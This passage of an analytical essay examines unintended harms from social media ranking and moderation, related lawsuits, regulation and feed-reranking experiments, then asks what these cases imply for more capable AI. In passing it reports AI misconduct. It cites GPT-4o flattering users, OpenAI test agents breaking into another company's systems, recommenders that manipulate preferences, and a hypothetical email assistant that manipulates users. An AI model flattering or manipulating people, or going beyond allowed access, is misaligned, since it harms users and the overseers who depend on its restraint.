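| Meta moderates Arabic and Hebrew differently, 2021 | It knew it had no Hebrew classifier for hostile speech; whether it expected the imbalance is unclear | Uncertain, but foreseeable |
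| OpenAI releases the GPT-4o update, 2025 | It had discussed sycophancy, and some testers were uneasy | Kind of harm anticipated, amount not |
| Google tunes Gemini's pictures, 2024 | No published warning | Unanticipated, though cheap to discover |
| OpenAI tests agents' hacking ability, 2026 | It knew the agents might attack, and expected isolation to hold them | Kind of harm anticipated, failure not |

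YouTube's 2020 decision is the plainest case of accepted harm, but one of the easiest to defend, because the company gave warning and softened the penalties. A designer can accept a harm responsibly by disclosing it and limiting it. Facebook did less of this in 2019. Its users did not know that the company was debating the weights, and when Mashable asked about them in 2017, Facebook said reactions counted "a little more than likes", although they counted five times as much.

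None of these companies is known to have wanted the harm itself. But people who sue a platform over addictive design may argue that the company intended compulsive use, because it made money from it, and that only the effects on users' health, such as depression, were unintended. Meta and the other companies deny designing their products to addict young people.

### Does the word "unintended" excuse too much?

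Nassim Parvin and Anne Pollock argue in *Unintended by Design* that the phrase "unintended consequences" has political uses. In a passage quoted in *That's important, but*, they warn that it allows people "to abdicate responsibility for the perfectly foreseeable consequences of particular decisions." The phrase draws attention away from the decision, which outsiders can check, and toward the designer's state of mind, which they rarely can. Parvin and Pollock add that describing a harm this way makes it seem too messy or too far out of scope for anyone to have dealt with before it became somebody else's problem.

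Facebook's case partly supports them. In 2021 Lars Backstrom, its vice president of engineering, said that any optimisation will be exploited in some ways, and that the company had a team to find them. He meant this as reassurance, but it undermines any claim that Facebook was surprised. If exploitation is always to be expected, then Facebook expected it in 2018 and didn't know only its form and size.

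One good reply to this criticism is that warnings look clearer afterwards than they did at the time. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know how an event turned out rate that outcome as having been more likely than people who don't know do, even when they try to ignore what they know. A reader in 2021 who sees "It's possible" beneath a warning already knows what happened.

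Another reply is that most warnings are wrong, and leaks and lawsuits bring out the ones that were right. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company makes 400 changes in a year and staff object to 100 of them. Twelve of the changes do serious harm, and staff had objected to ten of those. An investigator who starts from the harms finds that staff had objected in 83 per cent of cases, which looks damning. But only 10 per cent of the objections were followed by serious harm, so a manager who cancelled every change that drew one would also lose 90 changes that did no serious harm.

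The same figures show the limits of this excuse. Of the 300 changes that nobody objected to, two did harm, or 0.7 per cent, so changes that drew an objection were 15 times as likely to do harm. An objection may be too weak a reason to cancel a change, but it is a strong reason to test one, especially one that will reach two billion people. The excuse also applies only to predictions. By late 2019 Facebook's staff were reporting measurements, which are usually much less likely to be mistaken.

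The companies' defenders can also say that mixed motives are not bad faith. In a Facebook training video described by Hagey and Horwitz, an employee spoke of an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, then gave a business reason: "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them." Nothing suggests that the employee was insincere about either. A firm is better placed to treat its users well when its interests match theirs than when it must rely on conscience alone. But what a company does when the two motives conflict, as they did in April 2020, is better evidence of its priorities.

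Most of these harms can fairly be called unintended, but that is a poor defence where a company had measured the harm and kept the design.

### Hirschman's opposite doubt

Parvin and Pollock object to people citing unintended consequences to excuse the powerful, while Albert Hirschman had earlier objected to their use as an argument against reform. In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), he examined arguments against progressive change from the French Revolution onwards. He called one recurring argument the perversity thesis, which holds that trying to improve some feature of society will make that feature worse. Opponents of poor relief, for example, have long claimed that it produces poverty.

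Hirschman accepted that reforms sometimes backfire, but he thought this happens much less often than the argument's popularity suggests. He thought the argument attracts people because it neatly turns a reformer's own goal against the reform. Unplanned effects can be welcome, and an unwelcome one may cancel only part of a measure's benefit. People who run a policy can also change it when they notice it going wrong.

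The evidence on moderation mostly supports him. Warning labels reduced the sharing of false headlines overall, although a critic could cite the implied truth effect alone as proof that they backfire. Bans usually lost part of their effect when users moved elsewhere, but researchers have not shown that bans increased total harm. Among the chatbot cases, Gemini's pictures of German soldiers are a truly perverse result, and one that Google could correct.

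De Zwart argues that people who notice a bad effect may not correct it, because they value the main result more or because the harm falls on others. Between the spring of 2019 and the autumn of 2020, for example, Facebook's staff had noticed a bad effect but needed permission to correct it.

### What American juries have decided

Courts have begun to examine what the designers knew, though mainly in cases about addiction and children rather than anger or polarisation. A woman identified as K.G.M. sued over Instagram and YouTube, saying that she had used them compulsively since childhood and that this had made her mental health worse. She was 20 when the verdict came on 25 March 2026.

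The jurors answered seven questions about each company, set out in the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) and the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — YouTube* (2026). They answered yes to all of them:

- On negligence, they found that each company had been negligent in designing or operating its platform.
- On causation, they found that this negligence was a "substantial factor" in harming K.G.M., and that the failure to warn was too.
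- On knowledge, they found that each company knew, or should reasonably have known, that its platform was dangerous or likely to be dangerous to minors who used it in a foreseeable way.
- On warnings, they found that each company knew or should have known that users wouldn't realise the danger, that it failed to warn them adequately, and that a reasonable company would have done so.

A juror could answer yes to the question about knowledge while believing that Meta did not know of the danger, as long as the juror thought it should have known. The finding is therefore weaker than it sounds, because the wording covers both harms that a company foresees and accepts and harms that it misses because it didn't try to foresee them. De Zwart's table has no cell for the second kind.

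A separate finding comes closer to showing that the companies knew of the risk. On the *Verdict Form — Compensatory Damages and Claim of Punitive Conduct*, the jurors found "clear and convincing evidence" that both companies had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud". They did not have to choose among the three. Under California law, malice includes despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety, even without a wish to injure. Conscious disregard requires some awareness of the danger, so a juror who relied on malice must have thought that the companies had that awareness.

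The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70 per cent and YouTube for the rest. On 9 June Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. According to the Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google’s Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), a statement from the plaintiff's lawyers, she found substantial evidence of "willful and conscious disregard" in Meta's operation of Instagram. She also wrote that substantial evidence suggested YouTube had put profits above concerns about minors' safety. She was deciding whether the jury had enough evidence for its conclusions, which is a lower bar than reaching them herself.

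Causation was the most contested issue. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects platforms from liability for what users post, so K.G.M.'s lawyers focused on features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. The defendants replied that the content, not the scrolling, had held her attention, and that no warning would have changed her behaviour, according to LexBlog. Before the trial, the Los Angeles Superior Court (2025) had ruled that Meta could argue that content caused the injuries, but found that K.G.M. had evidence that features drawing her into compulsive viewing were a substantial factor. Kuhl repeatedly told jurors not to consider content, according to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026). In her June ruling, quoted in MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, she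 held that the evidence tied the harms to Meta's design "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared."

Design and content are easier to separate in law than in psychology. An endless feed of dull posts would not hold users' attention, so the two probably work together. However, a "substantial factor" need not be the only cause, so the verdict is compatible with part of Meta's position. The Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) quotes the company as saying that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app." Meta filed its notice of appeal in July, and Google said YouTube would appeal too. *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict Is Troubling*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, objects that the lawyers avoided both Section 230 and free-speech protections by treating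 the platforms as defective goods. It predicts that Section 230 will be a central issue on appeal.

A day before the Los Angeles verdict, Meta lost a case in New Mexico. The jury there decided that the company had endangered children and misled consumers about how safe its platforms were, according to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era* (2026). The jury imposed $375 million in penalties, at $5,000 per violation. A judge later ordered Meta to pay another $567 million into a fund for teenagers' mental health.

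*Meta ordered to pay $25bn to New Mexico* (2026) reports that in September a second New Mexico jury found 26 of 29 statements by Meta and its leaders misleading. Most of the attention went to privacy, but the Los Angeles Times' *Meta hit with $25-billion penalty for misleading Facebook users about data privacy* (2026) notes that some of the misleading statements were about whether Meta profits from misinformation or hate speech. In October the judge set the penalty at $25 billion and called the deception intentional, according to AP's *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*. Meta plans to appeal and says the state never proved that anyone was misled. The verdict is evidence about how candid Meta was with the public, but it does not establish that Facebook's ranking caused hatred or false belief.

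The other large cases have ended without findings. On 26 August Meta settled with nearly every American state. *Meta, TikTok Cases Show How AGs May Redefine Governance* (Kanefield, Kron and Craghan, 2026) puts the settlement at $17.1 billion. *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (Novak Jones, 2026) puts it at up to $18 billion, $5 billion of which depends on the states reaching similar settlements with Snap, TikTok and YouTube. The two young people chosen for the test trials after K.G.M.'s settled or dropped their claims, and in November Snap settled with two more during jury selection. More test trials are due in March 2027. Until then, the best-known verdict on addictive design comes from one jury, is based on one woman's history, and is under appeal.

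### Why the diagnosis matters

A remedy that works for one of Merton's causes can be useless against another. When designers could not have known about a harm, the remedy is research. Punishment could not have helped Facebook predict in January 2018 how Polish parties would respond to MSI, but researchers could have found out sooner by following parties and publishers from the launch. When the cause is error, the remedy is testing, which could have caught both Gemini's pictures and GPT-4o's flattery before release.

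Neither helps much with a harm the company has already accepted. By April 2020 Zuckerberg had the research and was willing to run the test, but he had made the launch conditional on MSI. To change such a decision, someone has to change what the company rewards internally or the consequences it faces for the harm.

A single lawsuit rarely costs enough to deter a company. Meta's share of the K.G.M. award is $4.2 million, which it earns in 37 minutes at its 2025 net income of about $60 billion. But thousands of similar claims are pending, and 5,000 awards of the same size would cost $21 billion, or about four months' profit. The states' settlement has already affected Meta's results, accounting for most of its roughly $10 billion in legal expenses in the third quarter of 2026, when operating income fell by 37 per cent.

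Liability could also unintentionally discourage companies from researching the harms their products cause. The Fashion Law's *Design on Trial* explains that the case against the platforms depends partly on what they knew, including internal research on Instagram and teenagers that leaked in 2021. A company's lawyers may conclude that it is safer not to commission such research. The words "should reasonably have known" limit that temptation, because a company that never looked can still be negligent. But punitive damages depend on conscious disregard, and the most persuasive evidence of that is a memo from the company's own staff. Courts could reduce the problem by treating a failure to investigate an obvious risk as seriously as a decision to ignore one, and by giving credit to companies that promptly correct the harms they find.

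## Can designers find and correct such harms early?

Courts can punish a company for failing to look for an obvious danger, but this prevents harm only if designers can find dangers by looking for them. They can look before release, when the design is still easy to change, or afterwards, when real users are reacting to it.

### What researchers do before release

*That's important, but* is based on interviews with 20 computer scientists at ten North American research universities. Half were doctoral students or postdocs and half were professors. All had built systems as part of their research, and nine had released at least one to the public. Everybody agreed that researchers should consider unintended consequences throughout a project, and 18 had already seen their own work cause some. Yet none routinely tried to anticipate them. Ten said they didn't spend enough time on it, and four said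 they spent none.

Most of the interviewees had learned about unintended consequences from events in their own work. One language researcher released a demo, expecting few people to try it. The public sent it more than a million inputs meant to make it fail, and the researcher spent nights fixing the system and answering critics on Twitter. Another researcher changed topics after reading Reddit comments about a project video. Otherwise, the interviewees thought about consequences mainly when a grant application or a conference required a statement about them. By then, they had usually settled the design.

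The pressure to publish quickly was one reason, and the lack of an agreed method was another. Some researchers also assumed that their university's institutional review board, the committee that approves research on people, would notice any wider danger. But these boards protect the people who take part in a study, and under the American regulations that govern them, they are not supposed to consider a project's effects on society.

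Several interviewees treated their good intentions as a reason not to look for harms. One, whose research was meant to reduce an existing problem, said, "it doesn't make sense for me to worry about the negative consequences." This mistake does not fit exactly into Merton's list. It differs from acting on a basic value because the researcher took a good aim as evidence of good results. MSI and the tuning of Gemini's pictures were both meant to correct a harm, which is when this mistake is easiest to make, but nobody has shown that the people behind them reasoned this way.

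Twenty interviews can't show how common these habits are. People who agree to discuss unintended consequences are also probably more concerned about them than their colleagues, so the problem may be worse than the interviews suggest. Companies may do better, since they face public anger sooner and can pay people to look for harms.

### Longer lists and better predictions

Designers can already buy decks of cards that prompt them to think about harm. One question in the Envisioning Cards asks what problems a system will face if people use it in other countries. Facebook could usefully have asked this before applying its multiplier for closeness in Myanmar. But in *Anticipating Unintended Consequences of Technology Using Insights from Creativity Support Tools*, Pang and Reinecke (2023) observe that such aids can be hard to evaluate and that people have often assumed they work. None of the 20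 interviewees used them routinely. Pang and Reinecke propose showing developers examples of past incidents, because research on creativity has found that well-timed examples help people produce more and better ideas.

*Farsight* (2024) puts this proposal into practice. The tool works alongside the software developers use to write instructions for a language model. It displays news reports about past failures of similar systems and uses a language model to suggest who might use the new system, who else it might affect and how it might harm them. The researchers tested the full tool and a reduced version, which had only an alert symbol and a sidebar, with 42 people at a large American technology company. Afterwards, participants were better at identifying possible harms by themselves and found the tool more useful than existing resources.

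Buçinca and colleagues took a more systematic approach in *AHA!* (2023). Their method pairs each way an AI system might go wrong with each group it might affect, and turns every pair into a short unfinished story. Paid online workers and a language model then complete the stories by describing possible harms. This produced 4,113 descriptions for five planned systems, and the workers and the model together described a wider variety of harms than either did alone.

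Both trials measured how well people or software could describe possible harms, but neither followed a product after release to see which harms occurred. A longer list is more likely to include a harm that eventually occurs, but it may be no easier to act on. Suppose, with invented figures, that a team working unaided lists ten possible harms, one of which will occur. With a tool it lists 40, three of which will occur. If the team has time to investigate only eight items and picks them at random, it will find an average of 0.8 real harms from the short list and 0.6 from the long one. The longer list helps only if someone can judge which items are most likely or most serious.

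Experts do not reliably predict such harms. Most of the researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann asked about flattering chatbots got the direction of the result wrong, and those who audited Twitter were wrong about anger. A company could find out which of its staff predict well by asking them for probabilities before each launch and scoring them afterwards. A common score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the harm occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives a harm an 80 per cent chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it occurs and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't, while someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25 every time. Most warnings turn out to be wrong, so it would help managers to have some evidence, after a few dozen launches, about whose objections deserve a test.

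Designers also need less imagination where they can test for a harm, as they could with Gemini's pictures and GPT-4o's flattery. But a test on a fraction of users could not have produced the Polish parties' response to MSI. Designers can only guess at such harms before release and watch for them afterwards.

### Watching a system after release

The simplest way to watch for such harms is to keep a small group of randomly chosen users on the old version for a year or more. Most product tests are much shorter and can miss a later reversal, like the one Facebook saw with notifications.

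The group also has to be large if the effects are small. Researchers usually want an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect that exists. With one survey answer per person, this takes about 15.7/d² people in each group, where d is the size of the effect in standard deviations. For an effect of 0.03 SD, that is about 17,400 people in each group. An outside researcher would struggle to recruit that many, but a platform with two billion users would need only a tiny fraction of 1 per cent of them.

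Even a large comparison group can't show how publishers and parties adapt. To measure that, a platform would have to change the feed for everybody in some countries or language communities and not in others. The estimates would be rough, because there are few such places and they differ in many ways. But they would be better than none, and platforms often launch features in a few countries first anyway.

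A company can't tell from engagement figures whether users are glad of a change, so it also has to ask them. The choice of questions matters, as the surveys behind MSI showed. In the Neely Social Media Index, an established survey, people report whether, on a given platform in the past two weeks, they have had a meaningful connection with others, learned something useful, seen something that affected them negatively, or seen something they considered bad for the world.

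For moderation, the most useful figure is the share of removals that were wrong, and it is easy to estimate. If careful reviewers recheck 1,000 randomly chosen removals and find 150 mistakes, the true rate is probably between about 13 and 17 per cent. Doing this for each of 20 languages or dialects would take 20,000 reviews, a small job for a company that removes millions of posts a day. Such a check would have revealed the errors in Palestinian Arabic without an outside inquiry, provided that the reviewers understood the dialect. Finding what the software missed is harder, because violations are so rare that reviewers must check many permitted posts to find a few.

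The European Union's Digital Services Act makes some of this a legal duty. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the "systemic risks" of their services every year, including risks to fundamental rights, elections, children and mental health. They must also do so before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks, which would probably have covered a change as large as MSI. They have to reduce the risks they find, pay for an annual independent audit, publish reports on both and give approved researchers access to data. Fines can reach 6 per cent of worldwide turnover.

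The platform assesses itself and chooses and pays its auditor. This is an obvious weakness, because a company that doesn't want to find a risk can define it narrowly. In February 2026 the European Commission made roughly this complaint about TikTok. It said in a preliminary finding that the company had not adequately assessed how infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and its recommender system could harm users' well-being, and had disregarded signs of compulsive use such as how long children spent on the app at night. The finding is an accusation, which TikTok disputed and can answer. But it shows that under the law a regulator can now object to a poor search for harm without first proving the harm.

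In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data on the site. Two months earlier, it had preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok also made such data too hard to obtain. Without access, outsiders can check a company's assessment only by running their own experiments on its site.

### Moving hostile posts on X

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 American users of X as the pages loaded, without the company's help. This is the experiment mentioned earlier, which shifted affective polarization by moving hostile posts up or down. They reported it in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, and *Science* published the study in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds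 alters affective polarization*.

A language model first picked out the political posts, then checked each one for eight things:

- animosity towards the other party
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for partisan violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of other people
- a wish to keep socially distant from opponents
- a biased reading of politicised facts

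A post that expressed at least four of them counted as hostile. Before the researchers changed anything, about a third of the posts participants saw were political, and a third of those were hostile, so hostile posts made up roughly a tenth of the feed.

The study ran in the summer of 2024, during the presidential campaign. After three days with an ordinary feed, participants spent seven days in one of two parallel experiments, each with its own control group. In one, with 727 people, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed, so treated users saw 91 per cent fewer of them. In the other, with 529 people, it inserted hostile posts that matched the user's politics, and exposure rose by 23 per cent.

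The day after the experiment, participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who had seen less hostility were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who had seen more were 2.5 degrees colder. Each result only just reached statistical significance, with margins of error of about two degrees either way, but they are more convincing together because they point in opposite directions, as the theory predicts. Questions placed in the feed showed slightly larger effects, and also showed anger falling by about five points out of 100 in the first experiment and rising by about five in the second. The emotional effects had disappeared by the final survey.

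Adding a modest number of hostile posts changed feelings about as much as removing nearly all of them. Adding a hostile post may therefore worsen feelings more than removing one improves them, though the estimates are too imprecise to be sure.

About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so few can have given answers because they thought the researchers wanted them. However, all the participants were Democrats or Republicans who used X on a computer and saw at least some political content there. The study doesn't show how long the change in feeling lasted.

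The effect on platform use is less clear. In the preprint, Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. But The Decoder's *study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that in the published version, people with the cleaner feed spent less time on X and liked fewer posts. ScienceBlog adds that they engaged at slightly higher rates with the posts they saw. It is therefore safer to conclude that the cleaner feed slightly reduced use.

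A platform that adopted this ranking would also have to decide what counts as hostile, and would face the same problems as any classifier. A post accusing a politician of abusing power may be true even if it expresses animosity and distrust. Facebook's staff had raised a similar concern about giving anger less weight.

### Five rankings on three platforms

A one-week experiment on one site can't show whether such changes last or work elsewhere. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a similar browser extension on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025. They chose three rankings through a competition among researchers and added two of their own. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to one of the five or to a control group that kept the platforms' ranking.

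Two of the rankings only reordered posts and comments. "Uprank bridging" favoured those that a classifier scored highly for qualities such as curiosity, compassion and reasoning. "Uprank bridging, downrank toxic" also pushed down insults, threats, fearmongering and moral outrage. The other three changed which posts people saw:

- "Challenging stereotypes" replaced the most political fifth of a feed, mainly with posts that went against expectations, such as a conservative praising a Democrat.
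- "Diverse approval" replaced political posts with others that a language model thought both Republicans and Democrats would find valuable.
- "Add news" inserted stories from 95 reliable outlets across the political spectrum, matched to the user's interests.

The researchers compared the change in each treated group with the change in the control group:

effect = (treated after − treated before) − (control after − control before)

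Comparing people's answers with their own earlier ones removes much of the variation between individuals, so a study of this size could detect such a small effect. In the table, an asterisk marks results that are statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The experience column combines the Neely questions, and a negative figure means people reported worse experiences.

| Ranking | Affective polarization (SD) | Experience (SD) | Time on X (minutes a day) |
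|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.15 |
| Uprank bridging, downrank toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | +0.48* |
| Challenging stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.36* |
| Diverse approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.51* |
| Add news | −0.044* | −0.068* | +0.19 |
| All five together | −0.027* | −0.038* | +0.32* |

Polarization fell by 0.027 SD overall. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other, which averaged about 40 degrees, shrank by about 1.5 degrees. This change is not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level on its own. The estimates also suggest that about half of the improvement came from people cooling towards their own side, which is not what most people who want less polarization hope for.

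Time on X rose by about 19 seconds a day, while time on Facebook fell by 22 seconds and on Reddit by 12. The paper's subtitle, which refers to reducing polarization "without sacrificing engagement", is fair for X but not for the other two. Among people who had not used X in the weeks before the trial, polarization fell by only 0.015 SD, which could have been chance. Much of the benefit may therefore have come through X, where Piccardi and colleagues had also found an effect.

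An effect of 0.027 SD would move an average person from the 50th percentile of polarization to about the 49th, which is probably too small a change to notice in a friend. Stray and colleagues give several reasons it may still matter. Affective polarization in the United States has risen by about 0.6 degrees a year over recent decades, so 1.5 degrees is about two and a half years' increase. Other remedies, such as guided conversations between opponents, have larger effects, averaging 5.4 degrees, but the effects may fade. Most of these remedies are also single sessions that somebody has to organise, whereas a platform can apply a ranking to everyone and leave it running.

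Small average shifts can also change the number of people at the extremes. Suppose polarization follows a bell curve and falls by the same 0.027 SD for everyone, which the trial did not establish. The share of people above the threshold that originally marked the most hostile 2.5 per cent would fall to about 2.35 per cent. On a platform with 100 million users, that would mean about 150,000 fewer people above the threshold.

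The trial's results probably also understate what a platform could achieve. The trial changed feeds only on computers, although most people read social media mainly on their phones, and publishers and politicians were still writing for the old algorithms. Changing everyone's feeds would give those writers a reason to write differently, although some would learn to imitate whatever the classifier labels as compassionate.

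These results call for some caution, because the researchers had named ten main outcomes in advance and only three changed significantly. They found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with opponents or support for political violence. If ten independent outcomes are all unaffected, the chance that at least one will look significant at the 5 per cent level is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. The fall in polarization is 2.25 times its standard error, which is good but not overwhelming evidence after so many tests. Piccardi and colleagues' similar result makes the finding more credible.

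By the same measure, the evidence that people had worse experiences is stronger, with an estimated effect more than three times its standard error. The attempt to correct one unwanted side effect had caused another. The decline in people's experiences came mainly from "add news" and "challenging stereotypes". Stray and colleagues don't know why, but suggest that news is often upsetting, that people dislike posts that contradict their assumptions, and that the new posts may have displaced ones that users valued.

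A company that looked only at engagement on X would have called "Challenging stereotypes" a success, because it raised both time spent and the number of likes, comments and shares there. The researchers found the harm because they had decided beforehand to ask people about their experience. "Uprank bridging, downrank toxic" reduced polarization by about as much as "add news" without a significant decline in experience, so the side effect may be avoidable.

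Outsiders can't run many trials like this one. More than 250,000 people started the screening survey, about 17,000 installed the extension, and just over half of those kept it for a week. Only 3,739 answered the last survey. Recruitment cost more than $400,000 and, according to the researchers, practically exhausted the American market-research industry for a few weeks. A platform could run a larger trial on its own users at little cost.

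### Meta's attempt to make fewer mistakes

Correcting a known harm can bring back the harm the design was meant to prevent. In January 2025, Meta said it had been removing too much content. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote in *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* that the company had removed millions of posts a day in December 2024, and that one or two in every ten of these removals may have been mistakes. That would be hundreds of thousands of mistakes a day.

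Meta limited its automatic searches to illegal material and serious violations such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud. For less serious violations, it would wait until a user reported a post. It also raised the confidence threshold for automatic removals, loosened its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender, and replaced its fact-checking programme in the United States with notes written by users. Zuckerberg said that Meta would catch less harmful material as a result, so in de Zwart's terms he anticipated the harm and accepted it.

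Meta's figures fit the trade-off expected from a higher threshold. In its report on the first quarter of 2025, Meta said that mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half since the previous quarter. Over the same period, bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07 per cent of views on Facebook to 0.07–0.08 per cent, and violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07 per cent to about 0.09 per cent. Meta called these increases small and attributed them partly to more people sharing such material, but violent and graphic content's share of views grew by 29 to 50 per cent.

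Meta reported that more than 90 per cent of its removals on Facebook and more than 87 per cent on Instagram were correct in the third quarter of 2025. On those figures, up to 10 per cent of removals on Facebook and 13 per cent on Instagram were still mistakes, close to the lower end of the estimate for December 2024. The total number of mistakes may therefore have fallen largely because Meta was removing less, rather than because its judgements were much more accurate. Meta also reported further rises in violent content on both sites and in bullying on Facebook, but said these were largely due to changes in reviewer training, which affected how reviewers labelled the samples.

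All these figures come from Meta, whose own decision they are used to judge, and Meta changed its rules along with its enforcement. A post that Meta now allows no longer counts as a violation if it stays up, so the figures for harmful content may understate what users would have called harmful in 2024. The averages also do not show what happened to particular groups or with particular offences. Meta's software still searched automatically for some categories, including child sexual exploitation, and users complained of mistaken bans in that category later that year. An independent reviewer could settle much of this by applying the 2024 rules to random samples of posts from before and after the change, including posts that Meta removed and posts it left up.

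## Do these cases show that good intentions are not enough for more capable AI?

Writers who worry about advanced AI often use social media as a warning. If software that only sorts posts could do harm its makers didn't want, they reason, good intentions will offer less protection once software can do more. In steps, the argument runs:

1. The systems that rank and moderate posts were simple, and their makers meant to help.
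2. The systems still did harm that their makers failed to prevent.
3. More capable systems are harder to understand and act more widely.
4. So designers' good intentions will not ensure good results from more capable systems.

No single writer puts it quite this way, and those who come closest give different reasons for expecting good intentions to fail.

### Changing the user to get the click

The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the comparison in *Human Compatible* (2019). In a passage reproduced in Murray's *Algorithms That Change Us*, he says that content-selection algorithms "aren't particularly intelligent" but can affect the whole world because they influence billions of people. Russell argues that an algorithm built to maximise clicks can do better by changing people's preferences to make them more predictable than by showing them what they like, and he thinks people with extreme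 political views are more predictable. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, calls this a "pretty bold and surprising claim".

Suppose a user clicks on 30 per cent of moderate posts and 25 per cent of extreme ones, but would click on half of the extreme ones after seeing 100 of them. Over 1,000 posts, software that always picks the post most likely to get the next click shows only moderate posts and gets 300 clicks. Software that plans for the highest total shows only extreme posts and gets 475 clicks, 25 from the first 100 posts and 450 from the other 900.

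Facebook's ranking formula scored each post by the responses it was likely to get, so it was closer to the software that optimizes only for the next click. YouTube's watch-time measure covered a longer period, but only up to the end of a viewing session. A company could still build the more harmful kind, which optimizes over a longer period, by accident if it kept whichever version of its feed earned the most clicks over several weeks.

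A study by Russell and others at Berkeley found that certain recommender systems manipulate users' preferences, beliefs and moods, according to CITRIS, a University of California research institute. The study makes Russell's mechanism credible, but it doesn't show that the large platforms' feeds have worked this way. The YouTube recommendations that the bots followed after 2019 did not drift towards extreme videos.

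Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, make a simpler argument that doesn't depend on software planning ahead. Clicks are only a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for enjoyment. Some proxies fail because people cheat. In one old story, a governor of Delhi paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people began breeding them. In other cases nobody cheats, but pursuing the proxy leads to a result nobody wanted. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of platforms that maximised clicks and unintentionally addicted many users, making them worse off.

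### How far the first two premises hold

Recommender systems are simple only in some respects. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, says a social media recommender needs perhaps a million lines of hand-written code around its learned models. A former Facebook employee blamed the platform's complexity for the company's failure to understand how MSI might backfire. The first premise is more accurate if "simple" means narrow. Facebook's ranking software could reorder posts, but it couldn't write a post, send a message or spend money.

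The makers' intentions were also mixed. Facebook wanted to improve users' well-being and to stop them from posting less, so a critic could blame the harm on the commercial motive and conclude that purer intentions would have prevented it. Gemini's pictures of German soldiers are harder to explain this way, since Google meant its tuning to represent people fairly. University researchers usually have no advertising revenue to protect, yet nearly all the computer scientists interviewed for *That's important, but* had seen their own work cause unintended consequences.

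The second premise is well supported for some harms and doubtful for others. Hendrycks and colleagues state the addiction and lost well-being as facts, but the experiment on X found no significant difference in life satisfaction between its two feeds, and the best-known jury verdict on addictive design is under appeal. Wrongful removals of posts, Gemini's pictures and GPT-4o's flattery are better examples because their causes are clearer. An argument about advanced AI doesn't need the claim that social media polarised a country, and relying on that claim weakens the argument.

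### Harder to understand, and able to do more

Hendrycks and colleagues give reasons to accept the third premise. Programmers write the rules of ordinary software, but a machine-learning model follows numerical weights that it acquired in training and that nobody can easily read. Its makers may therefore not know everything it can do, and they can't consider the consequences of abilities they don't know about. The language model GPT-3 became able to do arithmetic as its developers made it larger, although they had not explicitly trained it to. Users of a model that linked images and text discovered only after its release that adding the words "generated by Unreal Engine" to a request markedly improved the pictures made with it.

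But this kind of opacity had little to do with Facebook's mistake. Employees set the points for comments and reactions by hand, and anyone with the list could have worked out that a quarrel among friends would rank above a family photo. The employees failed to foresee how publishers and parties would respond. More capable AI therefore adds opacity, a less important source of surprise in the older cases, to the continuing difficulty of predicting how people will respond.

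Greater capability can also remove errors that come from misunderstanding an instruction, but not those that come from what the developer rewards. A model that correctly interpreted requests for a German soldier of 1943 would not have drawn the pictures that embarrassed Google. Better understanding would not have corrected the GPT-4o update, because OpenAI had rewarded the model for answers that users liked. A model that was better at predicting what people like to hear could have flattered them more effectively.

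Facebook already reached two billion people, so later AI systems can't reach many times more, but they can take more kinds of action. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test, which an algorithm that only ranks posts could not have done.

### Harm that nobody intends

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, use a decision tree to classify the ways AI could harm a whole society. The branches depend on whether one group is accountable for the technology, and whether that group expected a major effect, expected a substantial risk, and intended to harm anyone. The makers intend harm in only two of the six resulting types.

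One type, "worse than expected", covers well-intentioned projects that go wrong on a large scale. Critch and Russell illustrate it with a story about an email helper that drafts replies and privately tells the user why each draft is a good idea. The helper learns from which drafts people send, and people send more of them when the explanation makes them nervous, for example by hinting that a friend might take offence. Over time it teaches a large part of the population to keep secrets and fear giving offence. It takes years for everyone to notice, and the makers then wish they had asked users how they felt about their email, as well as measuring how much they used the helper.

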